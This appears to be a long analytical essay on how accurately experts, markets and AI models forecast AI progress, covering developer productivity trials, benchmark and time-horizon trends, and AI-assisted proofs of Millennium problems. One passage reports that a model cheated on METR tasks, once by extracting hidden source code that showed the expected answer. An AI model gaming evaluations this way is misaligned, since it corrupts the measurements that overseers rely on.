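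Experts who relied on published research would have expected a speed-up. Earlier experiments with made-up programming tasks had found that AI cut the time needed by 21% or 56%. Studies of real work had found 14% to 51% more output, but they counted things like lines of code, which AI can increase without programmers getting more done. The programmers in METR's trial were also unusually hard to help. They worked on large projects with strict standards that they already knew very well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

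After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, although it had slowed them down overall. But they knew which tasks would take longer and where AI would help more, and the slowdown disappeared on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings. By contrast, researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey were right about how many tasks AI would manage but knew little about which ones.

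### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

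METR thinks these estimates are unreliable and probably too low, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Timing the tasks was also difficult, because people often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

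The follow-up suggests that the programmers were wrong about early 2025 but may have been right about tools that arrived less than a year later. The experts' forecasts of 38% or 39% are at the edge of the range the data allow for the returning group and far outside the range for the new one. A separate analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot, so their expectations about where AI would help were still informative.

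Self-reported gains from AI are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median answers to the questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

The respondents also thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. They could have been right, since they were different people from the trial's participants and did different work. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also tried to check the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could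 see what two of them had produced with AI, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

This makes forecasts about productivity hard to score. A benchmark question usually has an answer within weeks of the deadline, but even now nobody knows exactly how much AI sped up programmers in 2025.

### What company leaders predicted

AI company leaders have made forecasts that are near-term enough to check, mostly about what AI would do in the economy. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling in forms and booking hotels. Judging by the title of Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Altman's forecast looked wrong a year later.

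How close the forecasts came depends on whether they were about what agents could do or how much people would use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, so it had roughly the kind of product Weil described, but few people used it. *AI 2027* had predicted in April that such agents would struggle to become popular. Coding agents did much better. Anthropic said in September that Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, so his forecast can't be strictly wrong.

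In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Fore (2025) reported that week that AI was producing more than a quarter of the new code at Google. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, an article in the trade publication ITPro, called the forecast nowhere near reality.

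Eleven months after Amodei spoke, METR estimated that about 4% of changes on GitHub came from Claude Code. That figure leaves out other AI tools, but AI's total share would have to be more than twenty times higher to reach the 90% he predicted. He didn't clearly specify whose code he meant, and his prediction may have been closer for the AI companies' own code.

Anthropic has also forecast that what it calls powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, but it is too soon to judge that forecast. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote a more precise version that could be checked, and gave it about a 6% chance. The researcher thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all.

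Managers elsewhere have also expected too much, at least about jobs. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of employees at their organisation within a year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). An even larger share, 39%, then expected cuts in the following year.

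### The Metaculus questions of 2019

Something unusual about 2025 could have made all these forecasts too high or too low. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of 111 questions that covers years before 2025 and more kinds of results. The questions were about benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in parts of machine learning, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

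In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. To test for bias, he looked at where each outcome fell in Metaculus's forecast range. When forecasts are unbiased and their ranges are the right width, outcomes are spread evenly across the forecast percentiles.

Prieto found no evidence of bias when he put all the questions together, because forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. When he separated the questions by subject, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. The difference between benchmarks and those two subjects was statistically significant. Forecasters also slightly overestimated the economic measures, but by no more than chance could explain.

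An earlier analysis, which Prieto summarises, looked at 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021 and found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Prieto's result shows how that could happen even while forecasters were underestimating the technology, because the direction of the average error depends on the mix of benchmark questions and other questions.

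Prieto thinks some of the other questions are poor measures of AI progress. The computing questions included the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run simulations in science and engineering. The number of new papers over six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall. So forecasters who overestimated these figures weren't necessarily expecting too much from AI.

The overestimates were also large. When forecasters expected too much, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th. Wider ranges would have helped with errors in both directions, while expecting faster progress would have made the overestimates worse.

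### Are benchmarks easier to forecast than effects?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that AI models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate that people with long timelines predict. The developer trial, the McKinsey survey and the predictions about agents and code all support this. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey also largely supports it, except for the question about revenue.

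One way to compare that survey's questions is to divide the actual change by the change the median respondent forecast, so that 1 is a perfect forecast. The five benchmarks range from 0.8 for SWE-bench Verified to 1.7 for Cybench. Revenue is at 2.3 and public concern at about 0.1. The respondents therefore did worse on the two questions about the wider world, forecasting too small a change in revenue and too large a change in public concern.

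Revenue is an exception to the view that people overestimate the real-world effects of AI. The exception might matter less if customers were buying AI without getting much from it, and METR's trials suggest that this can happen to some extent. The programmers who were slower with AI thought it made them faster, and some found the work less tiring. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. People can pay for tools they like long before anyone measures a gain in productivity. But forecasters who expected a huge effect on the economy should also have expected a lot of revenue, and the AI Digest respondents did not.

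The advantage of benchmark forecasts may also be smaller than it looks. Most benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how far off a forecast can be, whereas revenue has no such limit. The Hypermind crowd missed the 2022 MATH score by almost 38 points. In the questions from 2019, economic forecasts were less biased than benchmark forecasts. The median FrontierMath forecast in the 2025 survey was accurate in large part because o3 arrived halfway through the survey.

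Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to play *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old can. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she considers not far from what a ten-year-old would need, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 is $110 billion. Her range is wide, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion.

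## Why was the Riemann hypothesis expected in 2035 days before it was proved?

Forecasters' largest recent miss was on the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. They can track progress on a benchmark by its score, but an unsolved problem has no score. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and the company's model Claude had found and turned into 17 million lines of Lean code.

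Volunteers checked the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted it.

### The forecasts on record

In July 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was that someone would settle the hypothesis in April 2044, according to the list of similar questions beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). Sixty-five people had answered, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2030 to February 2075. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the median was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached 2035 just before the proof was announced.

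Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, says that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested a later date, 2050, about a month before the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says Tao "speculated" about that date, so it may have been a passing remark. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the problem because "we’re pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or else somebody has to connect two areas for the first time.

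A few traders' forecasts were closer. In February 2026, a proof by people and AI together traded at 20% on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, and one by AI alone traded at 3%. But only 16 people had traded, and the rules also required publication in a prestigious journal. In April, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%, though it covered only OpenAI.

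### LEAP's Millennium Prize question

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of them since 2000. In August and September 2025, the second wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked panellists whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, any of the seven. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

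The experts disagreed much more with each other. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81%.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result had in substance settled this question before Alpöge's proof did. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". The agents needed about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison. Scientific American called it the second Millennium problem ever solved. The result came before 2027, and so before any of LEAP's dates.

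The question may take longer to resolve formally, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Many panellists with low forecasts thought this wait made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. Someone who gave 10% for that reason wasn't necessarily wrong about AI. Anyone else who gave 10% gets a log score of −3.3 bits, because the event happened.

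Forecasters with high and low numbers relied on different evidence. Many of the high forecasters cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified by others as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Low forecasters mostly left this out or dismissed it as company talk. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Navier–Stokes was solved about two months later than the DeepMind chief executive had forecast, by a different company.

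Many low forecasters relied instead on a base rate. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of about 4% a year. Starting from September 2025, that rate gives a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, with or without AI. The median expert gave almost the same chances, 10% and 20%. The match could be a coincidence, since high forecasters mostly ignored base rates, but the median forecast for the next five years was barely higher than one that left AI out. The median expert went clearly above the base rate only for 2040, when the base rate gives about 46%.

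In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than others, and that only people's accuracy could show whether it was harder.

In the autumn of 2026, weeks before Alpöge's proof, the panel answered a similar question again. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. That is a high rate for a period of less than four months. If it continued, another solution would become more likely than not within about two years.

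### What a median of 2035 implies

A median date of 2035 means that a proof is as likely as not within nine years, though it is often misread as a prediction that the proof will come in that year. If the yearly chance *p* stays the same for as long as the problem is open, then (1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.5, so *p* is about 7.4%. The chance in any given week is about 0.15%.

The same method works for the other forecasts and for a historical rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that half of notable conjectures are resolved within about 100 years.

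| Forecast | Years to an even chance | Chance in a year | Chance in a week | Chance in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable conjectures in general | 100 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Tao's reported 2050 | 24 | 2.8% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 19 | 3.6% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Metaculus, just before the proof | 9 | 7.4% | 0.15% | 0.8% |

It is unfair to judge Metaculus by the 0.15% chance it gave the week of the proof, because nobody would have singled out that week beforehand. Even someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a proof within a year would have given that week only 1.3%, which is nine times the Metaculus figure, or about three bits better.

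A fairer test uses a period fixed in advance. The July 2025 forecast gave a one-in-four chance of a proof by June 2030. If that chance was spread evenly over the five years, the forecast implied about an 8% chance of a proof before 20 November 2026. That is about as poor as the XPT experts' 8.6% for an Olympiad gold medal, but much better than the date 2044 suggests.

The constant-chance assumption is only a rough guide, since the same forecast implied a chance of about 6% a year until mid-2030 and about 3% a year from then until 2044. The implied chance probably fell because some people in the crowd expected AI to solve the problem soon, while others expected it to stay open for generations.

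### Were the forecasts just old?

Many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts current, so Mowshowitz thinks that their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

Another question on the site suggests that outdated forecasts were a problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about an AI solving a Millennium problem without human help and getting the proof into a peer-reviewed journal. Its median moved later even as AI improved, from December 2033 in January 2025 to August 2035 in August 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. Over the same period, AI won gold at the Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. With only 14 to 18 forecasters, one or two newcomers could explain the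 first change in the median, but the second looks like the result of people not returning to the question.

But recent forecasts were wrong too. Tao's remark was a month old at most, and LEAP's superforecasters had just answered a new survey. Some Metaculus users had clearly updated their forecasts as well, because the median moved by several years between July and November. Old forecasts can explain why the Metaculus median was 2035 rather than, say, 2031, but not why hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026.

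### Six weeks out of sight

Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes a timeline of the work. It starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on what Alpöge calls the Stepanov determinant, and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

Stepanov's argument proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where mathematicians had settled the question long ago. The argument depends on multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge says that he chose to combine two ideas from a toy problem and found the right setting for them, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

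During those six weeks, only people close to the work could have known that a proof might be near. According to Häggström, Alpöge was also using a model that Anthropic had not released, so anyone who judged AI by the public models was judging a weaker one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* adds that, unlike other recent AI proofs, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

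Secrecy explains less about forecasts made before 6 October, because not even an insider could have named the method then. But those forecasters only had to estimate how often new methods would appear, and new methods were appearing more and more often in 2026.

One piece of public evidence did point towards a longer wait. On 1 September, OpenAI launched its agents on every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis. According to the account that Willison quotes, the attempts used about 300 billion output tokens (pieces of text) in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes. A forecaster reading this in September could reasonably have concluded that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach for the best model of the day, but a different company had the proof eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents started.

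### Claude's 0.05%

Claude made the worst forecast on record. It gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", according to Mowshowitz's description of a post by the forecaster Peter Wildeford.

If the chance of a proof stayed constant at 0.05% every 40 days, it would take about 150 years to reach an even chance. The historical rate for notable conjectures gives a slightly higher chance of 0.08% in 40 days. The Metaculus median implies 0.8%, so judged against Claude's estimate, even the forecasters who said 2035 were badly miscalibrated.

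When Claude later reviewed its mistakes, the biggest was that it hadn't treated the question as evidence that someone might already have a proof. People seldom ask whether a problem from 1859 will be solved in the next 40 days unless there has been some news. If they are 100 times as likely to ask after an announcement as on an ordinary day, a forecaster who starts at 0.05% should move to about 5% on hearing the question. The factor of 100 is invented, but even a much smaller one would have changed the answer a lot. Mowshowitz thinks Claude made other mistakes too, and that nothing had justified its confidence.

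The same reasoning applies to people, since somebody usually has a reason for opening a new market on an old problem.

### The proofs that everyone could see

Much of the evidence was public. A paper dated 11 August 2026, on which Anthropic lists Claude as an author, presented a result about the zeta function's zeros on the critical line, the line in the Riemann hypothesis (Claude, 2026). Alpöge was one of two people who independently re-derived the result, so anyone could have known by August that he and Claude were working on these zeros.

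Then OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October. One of them proved a "quasi-Riemann" result, that no non-trivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. Mathematicians already knew that every such zero is less than 1/2 away, but had never proved a smaller limit. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought a result like this was "complete science fiction". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it already has most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

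In response to these results, the Metaculus forecasters moved their estimate from the 2040s to 2035, which only about doubled the implied yearly chance of a proof. That seems too small an increase for a year in which AI had solved its first Millennium problem and proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

Their caution was reasonable, however, because AI companies have little reason to announce failed attempts. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the proof that until then one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A partial result can also leave the hardest step unsolved.

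Aaronson came close to the right attitude. At a dinner on 19 November, somebody asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things because of the 3/8 result, but he didn't give a number. The next day, a commenter on his blog reported having bet a penny on a resolution by the end of 2027 and said nobody had believed him. The commenter deserves some credit, but nobody has counted the equally confident people who bet on other problems and lost.

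### Is a famous problem harder for a machine?

Forecasters who expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved much later than other problems may have assumed that the most famous problems are also the hardest for AI. OpenAI's October release offers a rough test of this assumption. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published full or partial solutions to 372, of which 90 were on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

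Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model made progress on 18% of them. The other 282 successes came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most 8%, so the model succeeded more than twice as often on the more famous problems. This is only rough evidence, because AI systems drew up the list of 500 and OpenAI may have worked harder on the famous problems. Famous problems may also have a larger literature for a model to use. But there is no evidence in these numbers that fame made a problem harder for the model.

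How long a problem has been open is also a poor guide to its difficulty. *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) described the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that hardly anyone was trying to solve. A problem that mathematicians avoid can stay open for a very long time without being as hard as its age suggests. A mathematician on the LEAP panel had argued that Millennium problems can take up entire careers without being solved. That is a good reason for a person to work on something else, but a company can run its model on all of them for a week.

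The problem may still have been as deep as Tao thought. In Alpöge's account, ideas from one area solved a problem in another, which is one of the two things Tao had said a proof would need. If the account holds up, Tao correctly identified what the proof required but thought it was further away than it was. Mathematicians can't yet confirm the account. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

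Some people concluded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than expected. In a reply quoted by Häggström, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, accepted the point but added that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too. If the Riemann hypothesis was an exception, forecasters have little reason to change their other forecasts, but if people generally overrate how hard famous problems are for AI, those forecasts are too late as well.

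### P versus NP, from 5% to over 50%

Traders seem to have decided quickly that the Riemann proof was no exception. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. On Kalshi, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50% in a week, as the writer Patrick McKenzie noted in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

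Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but thinks 5% had been too low, so part of the move probably corrected an old price. He didn't know the market existed until he read McKenzie's post, which suggests that few people had been paying attention to it.

The rest of the move is hard to justify by the Riemann proof alone. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. A single piece of evidence supports that only if it is 19 times as likely when someone is going to resolve P versus NP before 2028 as when nobody is. An AI could easily be good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 and still fail on P versus NP for years. But traders may also have been reacting to other AI results that week. On the same day as the Riemann proof, for example, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

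The prices also didn't fit together. Kalshi's market gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution by the end of 2026, 37 days away. At that rate, the chance before 2028 would be about 85%, but the market price was 50%. A 50% chance before 2028 implies only about 6% by the end of 2026. Both prices could be right if the next few weeks were unusually promising, for example because a company already had an unpublished proof. That was possible after what had happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but Mowshowitz still thought 16% was too high. He had no strong opinion on the 2028 price and thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. Those later prices may have been low because traders are usually reluctant to tie up money for years.

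Another check on the price is how often Millennium problems were solved in 2026. Six were open at the start of the year, and two had been solved by 25 November. If P versus NP is a typical Millennium problem and the rate for the whole year continues, its chance of being solved is about 4% by the end of 2026 and about 35% before 2028. Counting only from 1 September, when OpenAI launched its agents, gives 16% and 85%. The 16% matches the market's price for the end of 2026. But a count that starts a week before the first success is almost bound to give a high rate, and two successes are very few to estimate a rate from. P versus NP may also be harder than a typical Millennium problem; Aaronson calls it the "Final Boss" of the mathematics that people have cared about.

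## What evidence do forecasters reason from, and how does each kind mislead them?

Forecasters of AI milestones usually start from a measured trend, a base rate, how hard the task is for people, what existing systems can do, or insiders' views and detailed models. They disagree partly because they start from different evidence.

### Extending a trend

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts for the end of the year on Planned Obsolescence. One was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

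To extend a trend like this, a forecaster needs a starting value and a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, to about 16 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of eight, to about 39 hours.

Both doubling times had support. METR's original estimate was seven months, but growth had since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 revision of its estimates, reports that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

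Cotra's median was 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, almost the same as the results of extending the trend with doubling times of seven and four months. So her range was about as wide as the disagreement over which part of the trend to extend, and she gave a one-in-five chance to faster growth.

Cotra gave up her forecast after seven weeks. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and paid more attention to the tasks themselves. Of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more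 than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

It is hard to say exactly when a model passed 24 hours. In May, METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, The Decoder reported, so METR gave no exact figure.

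In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The model was well below Cotra's January median or far above it, depending on how METR scored the same runs. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

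By 20 November, METR had longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A model had therefore passed Cotra's median within about ten months, and possibly by the summer.

A work week is about 40 hours, so the simple calculation with a four-month doubling time came closest. Cotra's March correction was probably too large. Faisal gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, 40 hours in late November would grow to a little over 50 by the end of December, about half of her guess. The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind.

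The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. This justifies extending the time-horizon trend, which METR has traced back to 2019, by a few years but not by thirty. It doesn't help forecasters choose between the long-run growth rate and the recent one.

Forecasters had a good reason to expect the recent rate to fall. Since 2024, AI companies had been devoting a fast-growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The slowdown had not come by November 2026,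 so forecasts for 2026 that assumed it were too low. It could still come later.

### Scores that stop at 100%

Unlike the time horizon, a benchmark score has an upper limit. If a score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, extending that trend in a straight line gives 80% a year later and an impossible 110% the year after.

Forecasters avoid this by extrapolating the odds instead of the score. If a model solves a share *s* of the problems, the odds are *s*/(1 − *s*). When the score rises from 20% to 50%, the odds rise fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. Another fourfold rise brings the odds to 4, a score of 80%, and one more brings them to 16, a score of 94%. If the odds keep multiplying by the same factor, the score follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 100%.

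An S-shaped score curve makes sense if a benchmark has a few very easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving model then gains points fastest while working through the problems of medium difficulty.

A straight-line forecast can also be too low. If a score goes from 2% to 8% in a year, a straight line predicts 14% for the next year and the logistic curve predicts 27%. So forecasters who extrapolate in percentage points tend to underestimate progress on a new benchmark and overestimate it on an old one.

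The two methods give different answers for FrontierMath, where the best score went from 2% to about 41% during 2025. A straight line gives 79% for the end of 2026, while the logistic curve gives 96%. Cotra forecast about 80%, starting from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of 37 benchmarks. The top model scored 154 and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169. That corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, and she lowered it a little because she expected progress to slow as the score approached its limit.

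Her forecast for the index did better than her forecast for the time horizon. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 167 in December. The same models were roughly on her trend for the index but far above her trend for the time horizon.

A logistic curve also needs a ceiling. Setting it at 100% assumes that every problem has a correct answer key and that some model will eventually solve it, and the real ceiling is hard to estimate while scores are low. METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to the time horizon because the early part of the curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

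### Assuming that little will change

Forecasters can also count how often something has happened before, or assume the latest value will stay the same. This works surprisingly well. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change.

A forecast of no change would have done badly on most of the AI Digest survey's questions. On FrontierMath, it would have missed by 39 points, while the median respondent missed by less than one. The median respondent also beat it on the other four benchmarks and on company revenue. No change was more accurate only on the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, where it would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points and the median forecast missed by almost 1.4.

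Lifland and colleagues also made their largest error on this subject. In August they wrote that AI seemed much more prominent in public debate than a year earlier, even though the poll hadn't moved, and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Someone can worry a good deal about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem.

Cotra assumed roughly no change in one of her 2026 forecasts. In a recent poll, optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by about 4 percentage points, and she saw no strong reason to expect a different result a year later. She gave +4 as her median but allowed for large changes, with a 20th percentile of −10 and an 80th of +8.

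Base rates are less reliable for forecasting AI results because they often come from periods when no AI could compete. For example, the rate at which people had solved Millennium problems was a poor guide to 2026.

A base rate about people can also mislead forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past forecasts of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters. His 2021 median for transformative AI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI safety are more likely than others to expect AI soon. He moved his median to 2050 in July 2022, after he and others had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and to 2038 by January 2024.

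Lifland assumed that one group leaned towards early dates, and he was probably right. But knowing that a group leans this way doesn't tell a forecaster how far its dates are from the truth, or even whether they are too early. Lifland corrected for the group's bias and ended up with a forecast that he later thought was much too late.

It is also natural to assume that extreme milestones won't happen because they never have. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high. By March she thought 10% was about right, because she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule it out for the near future. The milestone may still be unlikely, but the lack of a precedent doesn't by itself justify a very low probability.

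### How hard is the task for people?

When forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, they often ask how hard a task is for a person. Paul Christiano did this when he judged past Olympiad papers, and he later thought he had overestimated how hard the problems would be for AI. METR's time horizon also depends on how hard tasks are for people.

How long a task takes people only loosely predicts whether a model can do it, even within METR's own task set. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

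The human times may also be wrong. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, though he could not test this without more data. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would for an average professional, the estimated horizons of the best models are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

How easily an AI can check its own work probably matters more than how long the work would take a human. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) compares METR's tasks with software projects that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and inexpensive to check. Its author had expected AI's 50% horizon to be about four times longer on such projects, but it now seemed to be about 20 times longer, and well over 100 times was plausible.

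For some software projects, an AI can write a large set of tests and then keep changing the program until it passes. Mistakes along the way don't matter much, because the tests expose them. One researcher ran AI agents on two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On an AI research task that required good ideas, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

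For tasks drawn at random from work inside AI companies, the researcher thought the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. These estimates imply that the same models have horizons 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of work than on another, although both are measured in hours of human work. A forecaster who judges tasks by how hard they are for people will therefore expect too little of AI on large jobs that a program can check, and too much on jobs that need judgement or a lot of background knowledge.

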